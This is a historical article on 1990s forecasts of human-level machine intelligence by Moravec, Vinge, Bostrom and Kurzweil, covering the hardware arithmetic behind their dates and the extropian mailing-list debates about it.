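# Kurzweil-era predictions of human-level machine intelligence and the 1990s transhumanist debate over them

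## The predictions and the people who argued over them

Between the late 1980s and the mid-2000s, a handful of writers predicted when machines would become as intelligent as people. The best known were Hans Moravec, who directed a mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University; Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics; and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor. All four relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil also estimated how much computing the human brain does, and worked out when a machine of equal power would exist and at what price. They and their readers disagreed about what would happen after that. Many of the readers were transhumanists, people who hold that human beings may and should use technology to go beyond their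 present limits of mind, body and lifespan. Much of the argument took place on an email list belonging to the extropians, a transhumanist circle in California.

### The terms of the argument

Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of things a human mind can do. Great skill at a single task is not enough. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. The forecasters did not agree on one test for human-level AI. A common candidate was the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thought that the practical question was when computers would match people on tasks that require general reasoning.

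Superintelligence is a higher standard than human-level intelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. His definition does not require consciousness or a particular material, so a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could qualify. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them.

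"Singularity" has a less settled meaning. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling in 1958 a talk with his colleague John von Neumann, used the word for a point in history beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, joined the two ideas, using the word only for the rapid and hard-to-foresee change that would begin once greater-than-human intelligence existed. In a 1996 post to the extropians list headed *Extropian Form Letter*, Hal Finney reported that some subscribers took the word to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, and others a horizon past which earlier people could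 not understand later ones. He remarked that humanity was already in the middle of a singularity on the second reading, since people of a few thousand years ago would find most modern activities incomprehensible.

Uploading means copying a particular mind into a computer. Bostrom's history describes three steps. First, a laboratory scans the brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices into microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer runs the result. If this worked, the original mind would exist as software, with its memory and personality intact. The idea mattered to the forecasts because uploading would need enormous computers and excellent scanners but, at least in principle, no theory of how intelligence works.

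The remaining terms concern hardware. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. This became known as Moore's law, a name the forecasters used loosely. Bostrom pointed out that it was unclear which doubling time the law referred to, and that Moore had written about circuit density, whereas AI forecasters care about speed. He proposed restating the law as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar will buy, a quantity called price-performance. The usual yardstick was a $1,000 machine. Moravec (1998) gave an economic reason for the figure in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that nobody would build machines to do what people do until the machines' "brains" cost less than people,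 a price he put at about $1,000.

Computing speed is measured in ops (operations per second) or MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Most of these estimates counted an instruction as one operation, which makes one MIPS a million ops (10^6). Moravec estimated that a vision program can track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS, and that the whole human brain is equivalent to about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops.

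In the late 1990s, people variously assumed that computing power doubled every year, every eighteen months or every two years. The choice could move a forecast that needed twenty or thirty doublings by decades. By Moravec's account, $1,000 bought a personal computer of 1 MIPS in 1990. After ten doublings, the same money would buy roughly 1,000 MIPS (2^10 is 1,024). That would happen in 2000 if power doubled every year, in 2005 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2010 if it doubled every two years.

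A computer that reaches the brain's estimated speed is brain-equivalent hardware, whether or not anyone knows how to program it to think.

### The extropians and their list

Max More, then named Max O'Connor, moved from Britain to California. At USC he met another graduate student, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow, and in 1988 the two started the magazine *Extropy*. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, the first issue had 50 copies, the email list began in 1991, the first conference was held in 1994, and the website absorbed the paper magazine in 1997. Bostrom dates the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992, so the list seems to be slightly older than the organisation behind it. The founders coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) used it to mean the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity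 for improvement, and he described extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking.

The press took an early interest in the extropians. Ed Regis, who had already written a humorous book about cryonicists and backyard rocket builders, profiled them for the magazine *Wired* in 1994. The essay *The Politics of Transhumanism* quotes that profile, in which More explained that he meant his new surname as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static". *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to be immortal and to privatise the oceans and the air. Members noticed how they were portrayed. In August 1998 Bryan Moss, in a post on the *Image of extropianism and transhumanism*, recalled that a *Wired* article on wearable computers had called extropians the "dark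 side", and asked whether anyone had written to its author.

The list was large for its time. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which describes a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. It also repeats Wikipedia's roll of notable members, which includes Bostrom, Kurzweil, Finney, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the singularity. The roll does not distinguish regulars from occasional visitors. Bostrom, who was there, named Finney, Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Alexander Chislenko among the more thoughtful regulars, and called the general quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly". The public archive begins only in 1996, so the record of the list's first five years depends largely on participants'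 memories.

Forecasters and critics also met in person. The Extropy Institute's record of its *Conferences & Summits* lists Moravec as keynote speaker in 1994, Minsky in 1995, Drexler in 1997 and Kurzweil in 2001. Vinge spoke in 1999. The 1997 programme included a panel on the onset of AI, titled "Continuity or Singularity?", with Minsky and Hanson among the speakers. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom thanks Finney, Hanson and Sandberg for their suggestions on earlier versions.

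AI was one of several interests among the extropians. Life extension may have been the one they cared about most. *Wired* called it a favourite topic of theirs, and Robert Owen did not object to that statement in a 1999 post about the article. Some were also interested in cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010) credits More with founding an English cryonics organisation, first called Mizar and later Alcor-UK. Another interest was nanotechnology, which meant Drexler's proposal to build things atom by atom with molecular machines. The extropians discussed economics as well. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* has a reading list that includes Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's defence of a society without government alongside Moravec's *Mind Children* and Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.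 Brian Atkins, in a 1997 post headed *Technocracy R.I.P.*, reproduced another subscriber's recommendation of an essay that treated markets as "discovery processes". More later moved away from the libertarian element and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" among his principles.

These interests were connected. Reviving a frozen body would probably take nanotechnology, and uploading would take brain-scale computers, so a predicted date for the hardware could also be a date by which some members hoped to escape death.

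Some people on the list were still skeptical about dates. In November 1996 Yudkowsky proposed a pamphlet for newcomers titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". Finney criticized it almost line by line. He granted that 2025 might work for dramatic effect, but thought it very uncertain that either AI or uploading would arrive within three decades. People had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, he wrote, and progress had been almost non-existent. He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem in nanotechnology, because the best tool for building a molecular assembler is another molecular assembler. Even so, he found the pamphlet's outline plausible as a "big picture" of human history.

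Early in 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded a second organisation alongside the Extropy Institute, the World Transhumanist Association. In October 1997, in a post on the *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom had listed the other groups he knew of, in Sweden, the Netherlands and Boston, and mentioned that he would meet Pearce that Sunday to plan an association in Britain. In a later account of his own project, Bostrom wrote that the association was meant to welcome transhumanists of all political views and to be more academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics had seen in the earlier form of the movement. On 23 March 1998, in an *Announcement* to the list, he reported that the first issue of the association's *Journal of Transhumanism* was out. The only article he described was Moravec's paper on computer hardware and the brain,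 whose abstract he pasted into the message.

In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, were still arguing about the future of AI in an online debate. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer declares himself on the transhumanist side, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and More answered that people are dying of old age and AI could help them.

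### What was to arrive, and when

The table below lists the main predictions. Several forecasters appear more than once because they gave separate dates for the hardware and the intelligence.

The hardware prediction in the rows for Kurzweil comes from *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post that quotes the timeline in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His date for human-level intelligence comes from the publisher's note to his *The Singularity is Nearer*, which traces it to the 1999 book and to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The date for the singularity comes from *Technological singularity*, an archived Wikipedia article.

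| Forecaster | Year stated | What was to arrive | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Brain-equivalent hardware (10^13 ops) in a $10 million supercomputer, then in a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, through AI, computer networks, human-computer interfaces or biology | Within thirty years; he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 |
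| Moravec | 1998 | Brain-equivalent hardware (10^14 ops) in $1,000 machines | The 2020s |
| Moravec | 1998 | Machines that match people at every skill, social ones included | Within half a century, so by about 2048 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Brain-equivalent hardware in the fastest supercomputers | 2004–2008 if the brain needs 10^14 ops, 2015–2024 if it needs 10^17 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 |
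| Kurzweil | 1999 | Brain-equivalent hardware (2 × 10^16 ops) in a $4,000 device | 2019 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | Around 2045 |

Even the hardware rows contain forecasts of different events. Bostrom's dates are for the best experimental supercomputers in the world, and he allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such a machine. Moravec and Kurzweil meant a machine that an ordinary buyer could afford. Their figures for the brain also differ: Kurzweil's is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure, which is ten times Moravec's 1988 figure. The stated prices vary too. In 1999 Kurzweil also wrote of a $1,000 computer matching the brain by around 2020, and The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Human' machines*, repeated that price. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered his 1988 forecast as being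 for a $10,000 computer, although the book has $1,000.

Later readers have more often erred by treating a predicted date for hardware as a predicted date for human-level intelligence. In its review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kirkus Reviews told readers to expect machines with as much memory and intelligence as people in "another 20 years or so". Kurzweil gave that date for the computing power and put the intelligence ten years later. Moravec's first book, *Mind Children*, is easy to misread in the same way. According to its blurb, he expected "human equivalence in our machines" within forty years, which would be 2028, but people who have gone back to the text still dispute whether he meant finished minds or only computers powerful enough to run them.

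In his abstract, Bostrom promised to outline "the case for" superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. He explained in a 2008 postscript that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Vinge committed himself further. The writer Charles Platt had observed that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years to make clear when his own thirty years would end.

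Kurzweil and Vinge agreed much more closely on when machines would match or surpass human intelligence than on how long those machines would take to transform the world. The archived Wikipedia article sets their dates for the singularity side by side, Kurzweil's around 2045 and Vinge's before 2030, but the dates mark different events. Vinge was dating the first intelligence greater than a human being's, after which he expected the human era to end "shortly". Kurzweil expected machines to reach the human level in 2029, inside Vinge's window, and the singularity to come sixteen years later.

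## Moravec and Bostrom: dates from the computing power of the brain

Moravec and Bostrom both thought that slow computers had been holding AI back. If they were right, the earliest date for human-level AI would depend on how much computing a brain does and how quickly computers get cheaper. In 1998 Moravec went further and claimed that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which the journal published alongside the article, Hanson (1998) wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more optimistic about how soon AI would come, though he complained that Moravec had not tried to answer likely objections. Moravec cheerfully agreed that he had written a popular chapter, and said he was better at inventing ideas than at defending them.

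His evidence came mostly from machine perception. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text, but programmers had to build the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition followed a similar path. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, running on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of added signal-processing circuitry, could handle several thousand words from any English speaker after training on hundreds of hours of speech. Faster machines made it possible for programs to learn what programmers had struggled to build by hand. If that continued, better hardware would also make the software problem easier.

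Moravec had biological reasons for thinking the software would be manageable. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify each connection among 100 billion neurons, so he inferred that learning shapes much of the brain's detailed structure. He told Hanson that evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress.

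A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power also changes this kind of forecast fairly little. When computing power grows exponentially, the date comes only 3.3 doublings later if the estimate is ten times too low, and ten doublings later if it is a thousand times too low. At the doubling times people assumed in the 1990s, ten doublings would take ten to twenty years.

### From the retina to the whole brain

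To estimate the brain's computing power, Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robotics researchers had written programs that did similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Therefore:

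100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec then scaled up by volume. He took the human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops.

He found some support for his estimate in memory capacity. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits his estimate of 100 million MIPS. But the one-byte figure was an assumption, so the match is weak evidence.

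Dividing 10^14 ops among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so it assumes that someone has worked out what those groups do. It also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then to copy the results into each robot.

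Sandberg doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain. The retina is a highly optimised, fairly uniform sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do significantly more computing. He also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons rather than volumes, because the two tissues differ too much for volume to be a fair measure. By Sandberg's count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too small, but he seems to have got the direction wrong, since multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by his ratio gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS.

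In his other calculation, Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons each, connected every column to about 1% of the others, and assumed 100 signals a second along each link. At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. His two methods therefore give estimates from 10^12 to 10^16 ops, with Moravec's 10^14 in the middle.

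Moravec defended the use of volume on evolutionary grounds. One large neuron uses about as much of the body's resources as two small ones, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He accepted that the retina was atypical but could not tell which way this biased the result. His figure for the brain would be too high if evolution had refined the retina more than other tissue because vision matters so much, and too low if the need to keep the retina thin and transparent had held it back.

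Moravec had a better answer to Paul Hughes, another commentator, who thought that protein filaments called microtubules might compute inside each neuron and raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. His estimate starts from what the whole retina does, so it already covers whatever happens inside the retina's cells, unless the retina does something that nobody has noticed.

Moravec also used chess to check his figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer spends about 16,000 instructions on each position. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and concluded that the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported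 the retina calculation.

This proves very little, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina calculation had come out ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible. Deep Blue's designers also did not try to copy human thinking, so equal results need not mean equal computing. Chess is better evidence for the broader claim that performance improves with computing power. In forty years chess programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion, and Moravec attributed this to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

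### The cost curve and the $1,000 machine

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, physicists needed them for simulations, and plenty of people were available to do human work. He therefore based his date on when a $1,000 machine would reach the figure.

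One commentator, David Villa, thought the money would be well spent, because a $20 million machine might prove that human-level AI was possible, and one costing $30 or $40 million might exceed human intelligence and then design cheaper successors. Moravec replied that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions and that nobody in power saw enough need for it. Given how fast computers were improving, he preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" to campaigning for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner.

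To predict when a cheap machine would match the brain's computing power, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. It rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. It doubled every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and seemed to double every twelve months by the late 1990s. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but Moravec's line curved upwards. Sandberg tried to fit the data to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and reported that they were "just superexponential".

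The date depends heavily on which doubling time continues. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a summary of his book, Moravec (1998) put 1997 personal computers costing a few thousand dollars at a little over 100 MIPS. They needed to become a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. The table starts from 100 MIPS in 1997 and compares Moravec's estimate with the lowest and highest figures that follow from Sandberg's comments.

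| Computing power of the brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 ops (neuron count, low end) | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 10^14 ops (Moravec) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10^16 ops (Sandberg's columns) | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

Moravec's "2020s" is a little later than strict yearly doubling would give and fits a doubling time of roughly fourteen to twenty months. The table also shows that the predicted date depended more on the speed of progress than on the brain's computing power. With Moravec's estimate, going from a one-year to a two-year doubling time delays the date by twenty years. At the slower rate, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would shift the date by the same amount.

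Engineers were warning at the time that the trend would soon end. Moravec answered that they had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres and articles predicted trouble with heat, impurities and interference between wires. Manufacturers solved those problems, often with methods that had gone unused in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. He thought they would overcome the problems feared in 1996 too. He believed existing methods could last another decade and yield chips of over 100,000 MIPS, after which components that exploit quantum effects might replace them. On that basis he expected 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

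Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, thought the hardware for human-level AI might already exist. Deep Blue got most of its power from 256 special chips, and he guessed that a reprogrammable chip costing $20 could do the work of one of them. For under $6,000, an engineer could then give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power without limiting it to chess. Human-level AI would then be "merely" a matter of programming. Moravec granted that special hardware sometimes helped, as it did in graphics, but thought the advantage might not last. Robotics groups had repeatedly spent about five years making special machines usable, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

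### Why AI had disappointed

Anyone forecasting AI from hardware had to explain why AI had progressed so little while computers improved so much. Moravec argued that AI researchers had hardly benefited from this improvement. Computing power in general grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain.

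He blamed this mainly on shrinking budgets. In the mid-1960s, generous American defence funding gave AI laboratories access to $10 million machines. Researchers used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Budgets per machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper, so each generation delivered roughly the same power. In 1990 a $1,000 personal computer reached 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on the power available to AI programs doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998. Over the same years robots began driving long distances, and in 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

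Moravec had been saying much of this since he was a student. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) claimed that AI researchers ignored the shortage of computing power partly out of wishful thinking and partly because admitting it might make the field look impractical and reduce its funding.

Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a set of notes on an early version of the argument, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He thought existing computers might be enough if people programmed them well, though he allowed that the shortest route to AI might include the millionfold speed-up Moravec wanted. He also pointed out that a slow computer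 can do anything a fast one can, given enough time. By Moravec's own figures, a full analysis of one picture would take at most 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if Moravec had a brute-force solution to vision, he should therefore have been able to demonstrate it.

Moravec's later paper suggests a partial answer. Some vision programs of the 1990s took about an hour to find objects in a cluttered bin on a 10-MIPS machine, but he thought that research careers were too short, and computer memories too small, for much more elaborate experiments. Somebody who has to wait two days to learn whether an idea works cannot try many ideas, so slow hardware can hold up the search for good programs. This does not explain why faster hardware must lead to good programs, which was McCarthy's main doubt.

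Hanson made a related criticism of Moravec's examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on computing power, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, so progress in the first group was no evidence about the second. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec conceded that larger systems would need far more data gathering and experiment than anyone had yet attempted, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply them.

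Hanson also asked whose computer determined the rate of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing almost everyone and giving supercomputers to the few who remained. Moravec gave an example of 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS workstation whose power doubled every year for the same cost. Each workstation would reach the necessary 100 million MIPS in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million a year each for computers would have that power in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries by trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model still left out how many trials were needed and how their number depended on the number of researchers. By bringing in trials, Moravec had in effect accepted that progress depended on more than hardware, though he still thought hardware set the pace in 1998.

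Włodzisław Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, put the objection more simply. He argued that machines needed the right structure as well as speed. The "fifth generation" AI project had boasted of how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and little had come of it. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, he noted, yet nobody expects a mouse to think like a person. He estimated that the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times too weak.

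In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for a wider public, Moravec wrote that his assumption would be wrong if computers had enough power to match the whole brain but still lacked particular human or animal skills. Scientists would then have to find out what brains have that computers lack. He expected this not to happen. He predicted robots with the mental power of a lizard by 2010, then of a mouse and later a monkey, and by 2040 a freely moving machine with the intellectual abilities of a human being. The 2040 date is ten to twenty years after his date for the hardware.

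### How Moravec's estimate changed

In a 2004 account of his own forecasts, Moravec said he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice. He began in the early 1970s by counting the brain's switching operations and comparing them with those in computer circuits, which gave about 10^12 ops. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

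Two years later, he expected human-equivalent hardware to cost much less. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) calculated that a brain had the computing power of about a million PDP-10s, the computers that AI laboratories used. A small machine of roughly that class cost $1,000 in parts, so a million would cost $1 billion. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, but he expected the boom in microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the first five years and tenfold in the next five. Human-equivalent hardware would then cost $1 million by about 1986.

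Moravec (1978) was soon more cautious in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, where he returned to the ordinary rate of tenfold every five years and predicted a $10 million machine by the start of the twenty-first century. In the same essay he made a separate forecast without hardware figures. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had developed electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so by analogy truly smart machines should arrive by 2010.

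In the mid-1980s, while writing *Mind Children*, Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina and scaled it up by number of neurons, which gave 10^13 ops. For his second book, *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14 ops. His predicted date barely changed, because he had also found that computers were getting cheaper faster than he had thought.

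Moravec's forecasts moved later mostly because he changed his view of who would pay for the machine. Between 1974 and 1998 his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which added fewer than seven doublings to the computing power per dollar his forecast required. Over the same period, the price at which he expected someone to build the machine fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which added more than twenty.

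Grace (2015), on the blog of the forecasting project AI Impacts, noted that by 2009 Moravec had lengthened his forecast and expected computers to take another 20 or 30 years to match the brain. This is later than the "2020s" he gave in his 1998 paper, but it agrees with his 1999 article, which allowed 30 or 40 years. Both forecasts give a range of 2029 to 2039.

### Bostrom's two bounds

Moravec had one figure for the brain. Bostrom used a range. Moravec's 10^14 ops was his lower bound, and he calculated an upper bound by assuming that a computer would have to imitate every neuron individually. He took the brain to have 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and assumed that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and carry about 5 bits:

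10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17.

Bostrom counted one bit as one operation and gave the result as 10^17 ops. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together, which suggests that the brain does the same work many times over. He also did not expect the retina to be more wasteful than the cortex, because evolution had probably optimised low-level vision more thoroughly than abstract thought. Moravec's method was therefore unlikely to give too low a figure.

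However, he thought the first human-level AI might need more computing power than the lower bound of 10^14 ops. To run a mind at that speed, programmers would have to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something simpler that does the same job, and they might learn how to do that only after building a working artificial brain without this simplification.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Reaching 10^14 required a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. If speed doubled every twelve months, it would reach that level around the start of 2004, and if it doubled every eighteen months, around the start of 2007. Bostrom gave 2004 and 2008. Reaching 10^17 takes sixteen doublings, which leads to 2014 or 2022, while Bostrom gave 2015 and 2024. His dates are up to two years later than the calculated ones. With a doubling time of two years, which he did not use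 in this paper, the dates would be 2010 and 2030.

Bostrom was more careful than Moravec about how long the trend would last. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, that is, after 2012, and that forecasts for later years should rest on what was physically feasible. His dates for the upper bound fall after 2012, so by his own standard they are much less secure than those for the lower bound.

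He proposed to get the software by copying the basic principles of the brain. Besides a fast computer, this would require the brain's learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones already provided. He thought that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that neuroscientists were not far from identifying them.

Bostrom worried more about the brain's starting structure. If evolution had built a complicated inborn circuit for each mental ability, copying them all could take a very long time. He argued that it had not, at least in the cortex. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions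 and even across species. These findings suggest that much of the cortex is general-purpose tissue shaped by experience. They do not show what its learning rules are or how hard it would be to discover them.

Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need fifteen years, which meant 2012. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and had made much progress since, and that new tools, such as better scanners and recordings from many electrodes at once, would speed it up. This guess is the weakest part of the forecast, but without it the hardware dates indicate only when human-level AI might become possible. Allowing AI laboratories ten years after the latest hardware date to get a machine that powerful extends the forecast to 2034, close to the "first third" of the century in his abstract.

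Bostrom's agreement with Moravec is less impressive than it looks, because Bostrom took his lower bound from Moravec. He also adopted Moravec's explanation of why AI had stalled, which he quoted at length.

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) now argued only that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years. He kept the same range for the brain's computing power but assumed that computers would improve more slowly, doubling in power every two years. IBM was planning a supercomputer called Blue Gene that would perform 10^15 ops by about 2005, and he calculated from this that the best machines would reach the upper bound of the brain range before 2019. He added that the exact numbers did not matter much because the hardware would almost certainly exist well before 2050.

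Ellen Jenkins accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as a matter of processing power. He replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that he had used processing power only to estimate the hardware needed to replicate human thought. He said a machine's intelligence would also depend on its software, which he agreed seemed harder to produce than the hardware.

Bostrom updated the 1998 paper with four postscripts. In October 1998 he noted that the US government had ordered a machine of 10^13 ops for 2000, in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he reported the plans for Blue Gene and wrote that hardware seemed to be moving somewhat faster than expected, while progress in software was harder to measure. He also suggested tracking how much computing $100 million would buy, since supercomputers were now gaining speed by using more processors as well as faster ones.

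By October 2005 one version of the machine, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops. This was about a quarter of what Bostrom had expected from Blue Gene, but it exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain and fell within the 2004 to 2008 window. In the same postscript Bostrom reported that a study of early auditory processing had also led to an estimate of about 10^14 ops for the whole brain, which gave Moravec's number some support from a sense other than vision.

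Bostrom noted that a Swiss project called Blue Brain planned to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in much finer biological detail than he had assumed. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, two hundred times his upper bound. If that much detail were necessary, supercomputers would not be fast enough until about 2022 with speeds doubling every year from the 2005 record, or 2030 with speeds doubling every eighteen months. Bostrom wrote that the project's success would establish a firm upper limit on the computing power that human intelligence requires, but he did not claim that such detail was necessary.

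Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in 2005, and none in March 2008, when he wrote the last postscript. By then supercomputers had passed the lower bound for the brain's computing power, and four of the fifteen years he had allowed for neuroscience remained. In that postscript he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, and he noted great uncertainty about whether and when it would come.

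## Kurzweil: accelerating returns and the year 2029

Moravec and Bostrom had extrapolated the falling price of computers, and Kurzweil claimed to know why it was falling. If he was right, computing would keep getting cheaper long after chips had reached their limits, and forecasters could predict the dates of events well into the twenty-first century.

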